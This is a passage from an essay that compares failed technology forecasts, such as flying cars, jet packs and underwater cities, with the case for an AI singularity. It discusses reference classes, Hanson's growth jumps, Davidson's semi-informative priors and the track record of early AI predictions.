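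China's EHang already has the certificates that Joby is waiting for. Its main product is a two-seat drone with 16 rotors and no pilot. EHang (2026) reported in March that it had delivered 221 aircraft in 2025 and expected commercial service to begin that month. EHang (2026) reported in June that it had delivered four in the first quarter, and its operators were still flying internal trials. By September the company had completed more than 5,000 passenger flights in the city of Hefei, according to *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (闫, 2026), but it could not yet sell tickets to the public. In the Chinese business report *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引* (吴, 2026), the chief executive says that regulators became more cautious after a serious accident in late June involving a piloted light aircraft unrelated to EHang, and that this delayed the approval for Hefei. At the end of November the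 German investor analysis *EHang Aktie* still described regular paid service in China as moving more slowly than the company had hoped.

### Jet packs

The jet pack first appeared in comic strips, and Wendell Moore of Bell Aerosystems later designed a real one for the US Army. His rocket belt used hydrogen peroxide, which turns into hot steam and oxygen when it passes over a catalyst. A test pilot first flew it untethered in April 1961, for 13 seconds. The longest flights lasted about 21 seconds, because a rocket has to carry all its propellant and a person can carry only so much, and the Army lost interest.

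A jet engine can run longer than a rocket because it takes in air from outside. But any machine small enough to wear needs a lot of power to hover. For a pilot and pack weighing 120 kg together, held up by fans with a total area of 0.1 m², the hover formula gives a minimum of 82 kW, more than four times what a car needs to carry a family along a road. Actual jets push less air at much higher speeds and need several times more power. Today's jet suits stay up for several minutes, and people use them for displays and for trials with soldiers and mountain rescuers. An engine failure at 20 metres is likely to kill the pilot, since that is too low for a parachute and too high to fall safely. Nobody has proposed a way to make jet suits safe enough for commuting.

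### Underwater cities

Undersea colonies appeared in plenty of magazine art, and Kahn and Wiener's 1967 forecasts included them before 2000. This was reasonable to expect in 1967, given recent experiments with living underwater. In 1962 the French explorer Jacques Cousteau had put two men in a steel cylinder 10 metres down off Marseille for a week. His second Conshelf station housed a team at the same depth in the Red Sea for a month, and in 1965 six men spent three weeks at about 100 metres. The US Navy's SEALAB II kept teams of ten men at 62 metres for about two weeks at a time. Cousteau expected that people would eventually breathe water through artificial gills.

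The pressure 100 metres underwater is eleven times that at the surface. Cousteau's divers breathed gas at the pressure of the surrounding water, which lets people swim in and out through an open hatch, but anyone who has lived that way for more than a day or so must decompress for days before going home. If the inside is kept at normal pressure instead, every square metre of wall has to withstand about 100 tonnes of force. Both methods work, and navies have used strong hulls in submarines for over a century, but either would be expensive for a city.

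SEALAB ended after the diver Berry Cannon died in February 1969 while preparing the third station at about 185 metres. No other country or company carried on, which the accident does not explain. The oil industry, the most likely customer, found it cheaper to house divers in pressurised chambers on the deck of a ship and lower them to work in a diving bell. Remotely operated vehicles now do many of the jobs that once needed divers. The Aquarius station off Florida, 19 metres down, has room for about six researchers, and a few other habitats take guests or small crews, but nobody has built anything like a town.

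### Domed cities

In 1960 the engineer Buckminster Fuller and the architect Shoji Sadao proposed a dome 3 kilometres across over the middle of Manhattan. It would have far less outer surface than all the buildings beneath it, and so lose less heat, and Fuller reckoned that savings on snow removal alone would pay for it within ten years. Developers designed Seward's Success, a domed community in Alaska, for more than 40,000 residents, but cancelled it in 1972 after delays to the oil pipeline that would have brought the residents there. Winooski in Vermont considered a dome in 1979, when heating was expensive. Dubai's ruler announced a climate-controlled district with a dome in 2014, but its planners had removed the dome by 2016.

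The widest domed stadium spans about 310 metres, roughly a tenth of the dome Fuller planned for Manhattan. His 76-metre dome at the 1967 Montreal world's fair lost its acrylic skin in a fire in 1976. The Manhattan dome would not have been sealed, so it would have avoided the air problems of Biosphere 2, a closed complex in Arizona where eight people lived for two years from 1991. Managers there had to add oxygen when the level fell dangerously low. The main obstacles in Manhattan were cost, fire and the need for thousands of owners to agree. Heating, air conditioning and covered walkways gave people most of the benefit one building at a time.

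### The mile-high tower and the nuclear car

Frank Lloyd Wright presented his design for a mile-high skyscraper, the Illinois, in Chicago in 1956. The design had no completion date. The building was to have 528 storeys, atomic-powered lifts, and room for 15,000 cars and 100 helicopters. The tallest building today, the Burj Khalifa in Dubai, is 828 metres high, just over half the 1,610 metres Wright planned. The Jeddah Tower in Saudi Arabia, still under construction, should pass 1,000 metres.

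Structural engineers, including William Baker, who worked on the Burj Khalifa, think a mile-high building is possible. Lifts are a harder problem. A steel hoisting rope longer than about 500 metres weighs too much to be practical, although lighter carbon-fibre ropes can roughly double that distance. Each extra floor also adds people who have to travel through the floors below, so the building needs more lift shafts, which take up space the owner could otherwise rent out. Above some height, another floor costs more than it earns, and the reason to keep building is prestige.

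In the late 1950s, Ford showed a scale model of the Nucleon, a car with a small nuclear reactor in the back. The company expected a full-sized version to run about 5,000 miles before it needed a new core. Ford assumed that engineers would one day make reactors and their shielding small and light enough for a car.

Radiation makes that assumption very hard to satisfy. About 1.3 centimetres of lead halves the gamma rays from a reactor, so cutting them by a factor of a million takes about 26 centimetres. A lead shell that thick around a core 60 centimetres across weighs around seven tonnes, without any shielding against neutrons. A less powerful reactor would need almost as much lead, since halving the power saves only 1.3 centimetres. In the 1950s the US Air Force flew a bomber with a working reactor on board and protected the crew with an 11-ton cabin. It could use less shielding in other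 directions because nobody else was near the plane. A car in traffic has people on every side, so it would need heavy shielding all around, and it could also crash.

Nuclear energy does power some cars, but through the electric grid. Nuclear plants generate about two thirds of France's electricity, so an electric car there runs mostly on nuclear energy without having to carry a reactor and its shielding.

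### What stopped them

| Technology | Kind of claim | Furthest anyone has got | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying cars | Vague predictions, designs, and a dated forecast for 2000 | Certified aircraft, no mass use | Cost, noise, safety and rules; perhaps merely late |
| Jet packs | Fantasy, then a military design | Flights of several minutes | Physics limits flight time, and falls kill |
| Underwater cities | Fantasy, and a dated forecast for 2000 | About ten people for two weeks at a time | Cost, with little reason to live there |
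| Domed cities | Designs | Eight people for two years | Cost, with cheaper substitutes |
| Mile-high buildings | Design | 828 metres | Cost |
| Nuclear-powered cars | Concept model | A scale model | Shielding weight |

Physics rules out only a rocket belt that stays up for half an hour and nearly rules out the nuclear car, though a very heavy vehicle could carry a reactor, as ships do. People could build a mile-high tower or a small domed city if someone were willing to lose a great deal of money on it. The same is true of underwater cities, which also offered residents very little that they wanted. Rules hold back flying cars more than they do any other technology on the list, and air taxis may just be late.

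"Unwanted" is the easiest label to get wrong. Kay wrote that automated grocery and department stores, also on the 1967 list, were technically feasible, "but we don't want them", and in the same article he called internet shopping "a rather minor novelty". People who don't want a technology at one price and quality may want it at another, so a judgment that nobody wants it should include a date.

### Hall's explanation

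J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist and nanotechnology researcher, thinks that most of the predicted technologies that never arrived, including flying cars, were achievable and that society gave up on them. In *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018) he observes that energy use grew steadily for generations, but that in the United States the amount per person stopped growing in the 1970s. He found that old science-fiction predictions tended to come true if they needed little energy, as better communications did, and to fail if they needed a lot. He blames regulation, lawsuits and growing public hostility to energy use, above all for making nuclear power expensive.

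The hover calculation supports part of this, since a flying car needs about ten times the power of an ordinary one. But the 87 kWh for twenty minutes of hovering would cost only about $15 at American household prices, which is small next to the price of a $300,000 vehicle. The battery's weight is a bigger problem, and generating more electricity would not make batteries lighter. Energy use per person may also have levelled off partly because people never bought flying cars, and partly because oil became expensive and machines became more efficient. Hall could reply that cheap energy would have drawn more engineers and investors to such machines for fifty years, which can't be tested directly.

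Hall's case about rules and lawsuits is stronger. American manufacturers shipped nearly 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and Hall blames much of the collapse on product-liability claims. EHang's aircraft, certified and waiting in Hefei, also fit his account well. But after Congress limited liability for older aircraft in 1994, shipments never rose much above 3,000 a year. Fuel prices, a recession and a large stock of used planes had also hurt sales. American rules have let people fly very light single-seat aircraft without a licence since 1982, and these remained a hobby. This is imperfect evidence against Hall, because the same rules forbid flying them over towns or using them for anything but recreation.

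Explanations based on cost, noise and safety need less special pleading. A commenter on Turchin's post recalls that people could buy a personal helicopter, the RotorWay Scorpion, and thinks its price and the need for a pilot's licence kept it rare. American private flying has about one fatal accident per 100,000 hours, or one per 15 million miles at 150 miles an hour. American drivers have a fatal crash about once per 90 million miles. New Yorkers could once take a helicopter to the airport from the roof of the Pan Am building. The heliport closed permanently after an accident in 1977, when a helicopter's landing gear collapsed on the roof and the rotor blades killed four people there and a woman in the street below.

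The two explanations overlap, because regulators mostly restrict aircraft in response to noise and accidents. They differ on whether people would have accepted flying cars if the rules had been looser. Hall is probably right that regulators are now the main cause of delay for some finished aircraft. He is less convincing about earlier decades, when the machines were expensive, loud and hard to fly, and did not become common even in countries with looser rules.

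### Could the same causes stop self-improving AI?

Of the reasons a predicted technology might not arrive, a physical barrier would be the most decisive argument against a singularity. The nuclear car faced such a barrier because shielding light enough for a car does not stop gamma rays. No comparable obstacle to machine intelligence is known. Human brains show that matter can reach at least human-level intelligence, but not that it can go far beyond it, so a physical limit somewhere above that level remains possible. If machine intelligence were merely late, only the forecasts that gave dates would fail.

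Energy could limit AI progress, because training and running AI systems takes a lot of electricity, and power stations and transmission lines take years to build. If each generation of machines needed several times the power of the one before, an intelligence explosion could go no faster than the construction of power plants. Hall's thesis would then apply to AI more directly than to flying cars. The weakness in this argument is that better chips and programs could in principle do the same thinking with far less power, though finding them might take decades. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, whereas the laws of motion set a high minimum power for hovering that no design can avoid.

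Cost could stop AI progress as it limits the height of towers. Each extra floor costs more and earns less, so builders stop well before the structural limit. If AI research has diminishing returns, investors might likewise stop funding it while machines still depended on people to improve them. But builders have to construct a new dome for every city, whereas a company can copy a better program cheaply and sell it everywhere. Sales of one program could therefore fund much more research than one tower or dome could, although customers would still have to cover the cost of running the copies.

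Regulation and public refusal are also plausible explanations. EHang's experience shows that an accident to one machine can delay a different company's product, and a bad enough accident with AI could delay the whole industry. The largest AI systems also need big data centres and chips from a few suppliers, which governments can find and control. Societies have refused feasible technologies before. Scientists in China cloned monkeys in 2018, yet many countries forbid cloning people and nobody is known to have done it.

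Still, flying cars were unusually easy to restrict. Each one has to fly over other people's houses, so a government can stop them by controlling what happens in public. But a company could use AI to design better AI inside its own buildings before it sold anything. A rule against that would have to cover research as well as products, and hold in every country able to do the work. Armies without jet packs were at no disadvantage, but Vinge expected each advance in automation to bring an economic or military advantage, which would make it harder for countries to maintain a shared ban.

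Lack of demand is a weaker reason to doubt a singularity. The best argument for it is Pinker's point about specialised machines, since customers satisfied with them might never pay for anything more general. But developers can move towards a singularity without anyone wanting one, as long as they want each machine to be somewhat better than the last at work people already pay for, including designing machines. Underwater cities had no such sequence of profitable steps. Keeping ten people in a steel cylinder on the seabed already cost more than keeping them on a ship, and a town of a thousand would have had the same problem.

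## Which past predictions a singularity should be compared with

The second premise of the track-record argument is that a singularity is a prediction of the same kind as the ones that failed. The prediction of a singularity belongs to several kinds at once. It is a forecast about computers and economic growth, a favourite theme of science fiction, and a promise that the world is about to change completely. Predictions in these groups have come true at very different rates, so the choice of group largely determines how likely a singularity seems.

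Choosing which past predictions to compare a singularity with is an example of what philosophers call the reference-class problem. A reference class is the set of past cases used to get a base rate for a new case. Hans Reichenbach, who defined probability as long-run frequency, discussed the problem in 1949. Suppose that 2 per cent of sixty-year-old men in some country die within a year, and that the rate is 4 per cent for those who smoke and 1 per cent for those who run every week. A man of sixty who smokes and runs every week belongs to all three groups, and the three frequencies don't determine his chance of dying. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics, which here would be smokers who run, if there are enough data on them.

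This advice is hard to apply to a singularity. A narrower class contains cases more like the new one, but fewer of them, and there have been no past singularities caused by machines.

Defining probability differently does not remove the problem, as Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too*. Someone who treats probability as a degree of belief still has to decide which facts should guide her belief. Hájek thinks part of the puzzle disappears once people treat every probability as relative to a condition, because "4 per cent, given that he smokes" does not contradict "1 per cent, given that he runs", but he concedes that this does not tell anyone which number to rely on. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) also argues that the real difficulty is working out which objective facts should constrain a belief about a single case.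 According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025), statisticians can reduce the problem when they have many cases to check their predictions against, but they can't solve it for a single case, which is what a singularity would be.

### Beliefs in the coming of a new world

In 2010 a user of the forum LessWrong called taw used reference classes to argue that a singularity has almost no chance of happening. He recommended the outside view, which means judging a case by the record of similar cases, over the inside view, which means judging it by its own causes and details. He put the singularity among "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", which he called a huge class with a success rate of zero. He put superhuman AI among beliefs in almost omnipotent beings, and gave that class a rate of zero too. For predictions that depend on technology "which isn't even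 remotely here", he put the rate at tiny but perhaps not zero. He invited readers to find a convincing class in which a singularity would be probable, and doubted that they could.

Readers objected that religious prophecies rest on stories, while arguments for a singularity describe a mechanism. But taw's class also includes secular predictions backed by extensive theory, such as Marxist forecasts of a classless society, and even the religious predictions often came with detailed reasoning. The American preacher William Miller calculated a date for the Second Coming from the Book of Daniel, and the followers who waited for it on 22 October 1844 could have said that his calculations set him apart from earlier prophets. If a detailed argument were enough to remove a prediction from the class, hardly any would remain. This is the strongest point in favor of taw's position, because a person who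 rejects every comparison can protect any extraordinary claim from the record of similar claims.

Some readers also replied that new worlds have come, through farming, the Industrial Revolution and the internet. This misses taw's point, because he was counting beliefs, not events. To improve the record of those beliefs, someone would have to find people who predicted the Industrial Revolution. One reader suggested that the early industrialists knew an old order was ending, but most of them said so when the change was already under way.

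The zero success rate is still doubtful, because taw did not list or count the failed beliefs. If there were a hundred independent failures, Laplace's rule would give the next such belief about a 1 per cent chance of coming true. But people who make these predictions borrow from each other, and if the hundred failures amounted to only twenty independent cases, the chance would be between 4 and 5 per cent. Both chances are low but not negligible for an event of this size.

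### Reference class tennis

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects an intelligence explosion, replied that the outside view works well only in cases like those where psychologists have tested it. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and actually finished one day before. They told the experimenters that they had finished similar work in the past one day before the deadline. They would have predicted better by repeating that answer and ignoring their plans.

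Yudkowsky thinks comparing a new student essay with earlier ones works because the new one differs from them no more than they differ from each other. He compares it to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already yielded many similar balls. An AI that redesigns itself does not meet this condition, because it differs from the prophecies of Daniel or the invention of farming far more than one student essay differs from another.

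Without close precedents, each debater can answer the other's reference class with one that favours his own side, which Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis". He could put self-improving AI in a class with the origin of life and the arrival of human designers, and conclude that anyone who expects things to continue as before will look foolish. As a parody, he put taw's scepticism in the class of "beliefs the future will be just like the past", with a success rate of zero. He would rather use no class and reason from causes to weak, vague predictions, for instance that some AI will eventually improve itself very quickly.

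He also objects to stopping at the outside view. In the essay example, there is evidence that students who go on to consider the details make worse estimates. Nobody has shown this for forecasts of events decades away, so calling an estimate "the outside view" is no reason to refuse further arguments. This is a sound objection to the fourth premise of the track-record argument.

Yudkowsky's condition is reasonable for estimating a precise base rate, but too strict as a test of whether the past is relevant at all. One reader listed long-range questions on which people would have done well to ignore the details. For example, experts repeatedly expected a shortage of coal, food or oil to end economic growth, but growth continued. Yudkowsky answered that the examples might be cherry-picked. That objection is fair, but it would not apply to a proper count of past predictions.

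The same reader offered a better sceptical argument than taw's. Aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and computers all arrived, and none of them moved economic growth far from its long-run trend. Superhuman AI could therefore arrive and still change less than its advocates expect. The reader admitted that the Industrial Revolution might be a counterexample.

Causal reasoning about the distant future also has a track record. Kahn and Wiener reasoned from causes when they called a hundred innovations "very likely", and about half of their forecasts failed. Yudkowsky prefers vague conclusions, so he should be wrong less often than they were, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

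### Would taw's method rule out every new technology?

Several readers thought that taw's method, applied consistently, would count against any invention, because every attempt at something new fails until the first success. One reader pointed out in 2010 that nobody had ever mass-produced 16-nanometre processors, but chip makers did so a few years later. Simon Newcomb's case against the aeroplane rested partly on similar reasoning.

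The objection is partly right. A low base rate doesn't rule anything out, and it is compatible with a few surprising successes. Suppose that people in 1900 were hoping for fifty long-sought inventions, and that only one, the aeroplane, arrived in the next decade. A forecaster who had given each invention a 2 per cent chance would have been perfectly calibrated.

Her weakness is that she would also have given perpetual motion a 2 per cent chance. If a class consists of attempts at something nobody has yet done, its success rate is zero whether a breakthrough is near or the thing is impossible, so the rate cannot distinguish the two cases. Physicists reject perpetual motion because it would violate the conservation of energy, and they would do so even if nobody had ever tried to build such a machine. The objection therefore defeats taw's figure for omnipotent beings, as applied to AI, because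 that figure shows only that nobody has built one yet. The objection is weaker against his class of beliefs in a new world, which is defined by a type of expectation and could have contained successes.

### Hanson's jumps in economic growth

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, compares a singularity with past jumps in the rate of growth. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he divides human history into three periods of roughly steady growth. The hunter-gatherer population doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming population doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Each transition made growth 60 to 250 times faster. If another such jump happened, Hanson writes, the world economy would soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month".

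His causal argument for taking the comparison seriously is that wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries. A machine that could replace human labour would affect nearly the whole economy, whereas better farming or transport affects a small part of it.

The arithmetic in the article does not quite work. Dividing 15 years by 60 gives three months, and dividing it by 250 gives three weeks. Hanson's shorter range fits a model in Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which estimates that industry on its own doubles in 6.3 years and that the world is still partway through the change from farming. In that paper he fitted two models to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. One simply adds four exponential curves. The other, which he prefers, combines three curves $x$, $y$ and $z$ by repeated use of

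$$(x^a+y^a)^{1/a},$$

where a large $a$ makes the switch from one kind of growth to the next abrupt and a small $a$ makes it gradual. He then assumed that the next jump would resemble one of the earlier ones.

| Model | Average error | Possible dates for the next jump | Possible doubling times after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four curves added together | 1.8% | 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162 | 18 days to 4 years |
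| Three curves combined | 1.7% | 1976 or 1996 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

The two models fit the past almost equally well, yet one allows a doubling time of four years and the other only weeks. The preferred model also puts the jump at dates that have passed. Hanson's summaries vary in confidence. In the abstract of the later version, Hanson (2000) claims only that the record "weakly suggests" a new kind of growth within a century. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner*, used a different model and arrived at about a century and a half.

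Two jumps are also too few to give a stable rate. Two in two million years is about 0.01 per cent per century. But the economy has doubled about 26 times in that period, by Hanson's count, and two jumps in 26 doublings is about 8 per cent per doubling. At 15 years per doubling, the chance of a jump in the next century would then be

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{2}{26}\right)^{100/15}\approx 41\ \text{per cent}.$$

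The two calculations use the same class and events and differ only in the unit counted. Hanson thinks a larger economy produces more inventions, which would make counting by doublings more sensible, but that is an argument from causes.

*Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double, starting from the year 0. The first doubling took 1,000 years and the next 600, and later ones fell to 15 years by 1975. Since then each has taken 20 years or more. Growth has therefore accelerated over the two thousand years as a whole but slowed mildly over the last fifty. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear which trend deserves more weight. The early figures are also poor, because economists derive them from rough population estimates by assuming that most people lived near subsistence. One commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had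 published a mathematical model of long-run growth, doubted that "fancy math" added much to verbal argument on such data.

Hanson's class also serves a different purpose from taw's. It contains jumps that happened, whether or not anyone foresaw them, and leaves out jumps that people predicted but that never came. It can suggest how large a jump might be and, very roughly, how often one comes, but not how far to trust a person who predicts one.

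### Different readings of technological history

People choose different classes partly because they already have different views of history. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace much of the dispute over AI's future to such views. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics". Strong transformationalists such as Kurzweil consider the change inevitable, while weaker ones such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom consider it likely. Weak skeptics also fit curves to long stretches of history but get different results. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can say much about technology in the long run. (Fisher and Severini count Vinge among the strong transformationalists, which suits his early writing better than his 1993 essay, where he allowed that a singularity might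 be impossible.)

Fisher and Severini think everyone in the debate has to answer three questions, openly or not: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and people would recognise it, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether new ideas will arrive faster than the obstacles to further progress. If obstacles grow faster, technology stagnates, and if ideas grow faster, the result is a singularity. They cite economists who found that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so research effort has to double in that time to keep progress steady.

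Kurzweil's dispute with Theodore Modis, a forecaster who studies growth curves, shows how the same data can support both sides. Modis thinks that most growth follows an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off at some limit $L$:

$$\frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}\approx L\,e^{k(t-t_0)}\quad\text{when } t \text{ is well before } t_0.$$

The right-hand side is an exponential, so early data can't show whether a limit exists or where it is. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve but believes a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off.

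Both sides have made bad forecasts by extrapolating past growth. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extended the growth of coal output to technology and thought in general, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Modis fitted an S-curve to American internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent. Fisher and Severini report that it reached around 92 per cent and was still rising. A sceptic who counts Adams's forecast should count Modis's as well.

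Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry a heavy burden, since they must defend an answer to each of the three questions, and that none of the answers can be proved scientifically. This argument is convincing against people who call a singularity inevitable. It is weaker against people who give it a probability, because Fisher and Severini's own framework implies that a sceptic who says "probably not" must also answer the three questions. Some of these matters are also settled by waiting, as Adams's and Modis's predictions were, even if waiting can't prove a general theory of history.

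### When the classes disagree

A reference class is useful when the feature that defines it is correlated with whatever caused the past results. A student's late essays are a useful class because the same habits delay each one. So anyone who proposes a class for the singularity should say what made its members succeed or fail, and why the same cause would apply again. Many beliefs in a new world spread because people wanted them to be true, and the same wish may attract people to a singularity, especially to Kurzweil's version, which promises very long lives. This is a reason to discount enthusiasm for the idea, but that wish doesn't affect what machines can do.

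A simple definition of the class also helps. One of taw's readers defended cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, by proposing a class of technologies that depend only on biological information being recoverable from a frozen state and fundamental particles being indistinguishable. A class defined so closely around one case just restates the argument for that case. A class is harder to abuse if somebody could have defined it without knowing the answer.

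Several classes will usually survive these tests, and choosing only one of them throws information away. If $w_i$ is the weight a person gives to class $i$, and $r_i$ is the rate that the class suggests, she can combine them as

$$P(S)=\sum_i w_i r_i.$$

The rates and weights below are invented to show how the method would apply to a singularity before 2100. The rate for computing is lower than the figure of about 80 per cent that Albright found, because a singularity would involve far more than the continuation of a hardware trend. Past forecasts about AI would form another, more closely related class.

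| Class | Assumed rate | Sceptic's weight | Believer's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs in a new world | 1% | 50% | 10% |
| Gadgets pictured by futurists | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Forecasts about computing | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Jumps in economic growth | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| **Combined probability** | | **12.5%** | **35%** |

The figures for the classes range from 1 to 60 per cent, but the two people's overall estimates differ by only about a factor of three. The sceptic gives computing and growth only a fifth of the total weight, yet 9 of her 12.5 percentage points come from them. To reach taw's near-zero figure, she would have to be almost certain that those two classes are irrelevant.

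This way of averaging is correct if exactly one class is the right guide and the weights are her probabilities for which one it is. Another method, taking a weighted average of the log odds, would give the sceptic about 5 per cent and the believer about 27. A report should therefore give the range as well as the average, since an average of 12.5 per cent could also come from four classes that all gave about 12 per cent, which would be a much firmer estimate.

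### Davidson's semi-informative priors

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, is the most developed attempt to do this for AI. Davidson estimated when people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. AGI would not by itself be a singularity, because an intelligence explosion might not follow. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began in earnest, and who has since learned only how much effort went into the field and that nobody has built AGI.

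Laplace's rule, applied to the 64 years of failure to build AGI up to 2020, gives a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejects this result because the rule starts from a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year. In 1956 the rule would have given a 95 per cent chance of AGI within twenty years, an estimate that no record of past technologies supports.

He replaces the 50 per cent with a lower first-trial probability. He also lets the user choose how quickly failures reduce the estimate, when the count begins, and whether a trial is a year, an amount of research work or an amount of computing. In the version he favours, with a first-trial probability of $1/X$, the chance of success in the next $t$ trials after $n$ failures works out as

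$$\frac{t}{X+n+t-1}.$$

Setting $X=2$ gives back Laplace's rule. To choose $X$, Davidson considered classes such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and technologies that transform work and society. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 per year. The formula also shows how much the record of failure matters:

| First-trial probability | Chance in 16 years, with no failures yet | Chance in 16 years, after 64 failures |
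|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 9% |
| 1 in 300 | 5% | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The failures make a large difference only to someone who expected quick success. Someone who thought from the start that AGI would take centuries learns very little from 64 years without it. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is not strong evidence against AGI by 2036, and that anyone who puts the probability below about 5 per cent must be relying mainly on an initial belief that AGI would be very hard.

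The central estimate for AGI by 2036 rises from 4 per cent to 8 or 15 if one counts trials by research work or computing instead of years, because both inputs were growing fast and many more trials would fit in before then. Davidson gave each of the three ways of counting a 30 per cent weight and reserved 10 per cent for the possibility that AGI is impossible. After adjusting the weights for the failure to date, he estimated a probability of about 8 per cent by 2036 (plausible range 1 to 18) and about 20 per cent by 2100 (5 to 35). He set the weights by intuition and calls many of the inputs highly subjective.

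Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that the method treats the development of AGI as a series of separate attempts, each of which might succeed. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objects that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability, and calls the result useless. Davidson answers that the trials are a convenient way to describe how much total effort AGI might take and need not be real, and he argues that other ways of describing it would give similar results. This answers the complaint about trials, but the result still depends mostly on the first-trial probability, which rests on a loose judgment about a few broad classes.

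A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* raised another objection, based on observer selection. More people take an interest in the timing of AI as AGI approaches, the reader argued, so someone interested now should expect to be living near the end of the wait, and the estimate should be higher. This assumes that the wait ends in AGI, but interest in a technology can also grow for years and then fade, as it did with undersea living in the 1960s.

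A comment on another copy of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* argues that if the reference classes justify Davidson's starting probability for AGI, they should justify a similar one for mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality, or medicine that adds more than a year to life expectancy every year. A few per cent for each over 16 years is not absurd, and a forecaster could test it by listing many such technologies and eventually counting how many had arrived. But the comparison does mean that Davidson's starting figure is based on almost nothing specific to AI.

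## The record of predictions about artificial intelligence

Forecasts about AI itself are the closest comparison for a singularity, and they give a sceptic much better evidence than forecasts of underwater cities. They concern a singularity or the step just before it, many give dates, and some came from the founders of the field. Researchers have been predicting dates for human-level machines since the 1950s, and all the dates up to 2000 passed without such a machine.

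| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer is world chess champion by 1967 | Failed; it took until 1997 |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do by 1980 | Failed |
| Good | 1962 | An intelligence explosion in 1978 | Failed |
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine by 2000, "more probable than not" | Did not happen |
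| Minsky | 1967 | AI "substantially solved" within a generation | Failed |
| Good | 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years | Failed |
| Moravec | 1988 | Machines equal people within forty years | Open until 2028, but he later said 2040 |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity by 2045 | Open |

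### The founders' dates

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs, said in a 1957 lecture that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create" (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2020). They expected a computer to become world chess champion within ten years and to write music that critics took seriously. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after their deadline.

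Simon's best-known sentence, that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", dates from 1960, though it is often dated to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of early AI forecasts, read the sentence in context and doubts that Simon meant a machine with a general human-level mind. Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in driving earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, but this means only that those jobs would be relatively cheaper to leave to people. He still thought machines would be technically able to do all the work, and they were far from able to do so by 1980 or 1985.

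I. J. Good changed his predicted date for a really useful artificial brain several times. In 1959 he guessed it would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which means between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he said 1978, at a cost of about 500 million dollars, within a factor of ten either way. By 1970 his date was about 1994. His expected wait went from 20 years to 16 and then to 24, so it was longer in 1970 than in 1959. His 1965 prediction is the one people quote, but it is the hardest to score because he called it only "more probable than not". If that meant 60 per cent, a perfectly calibrated person would be wrong about four such predictions in ten.

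Marvin Minsky, another founder, is often quoted as telling *Life* magazine in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. The quotation is too doubtful to use as evidence. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a rebuttal at the time, and other researchers interviewed by the journalist complained of invented quotations. The article also misspelled the name of its main subject, a robot, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Sceptics can rely instead on Minsky's own writing from 1967, in which he predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

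The founders who published dates may not have been typical. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated when machines would reach adult human intelligence. About 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said more than 50 years, which meant after 2022. Muehlhauser also found that most early AI papers contained no forecast, and he suspects that doubters had less reason to write one down.

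### Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his predicted dates on computing power. In the early 1970s he was trying to make a computer see in stereo, and the laboratory's machine was hopelessly slow. Moravec (2004) writes in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that this convinced him AI needed enormously more speed and memory. His adviser John McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed a theoretical breakthrough.

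In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) expected machines to reach human equivalence within forty years. Readers still disagree about whether that date applies to intelligence or only to the hardware for it. His later work dated the two separately. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) predicted that cheap machines would have enough computing power in the 2020s, and his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots* gave 2040 as the date for a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities. The expected wait was therefore about forty years in both 1988 and 1999.

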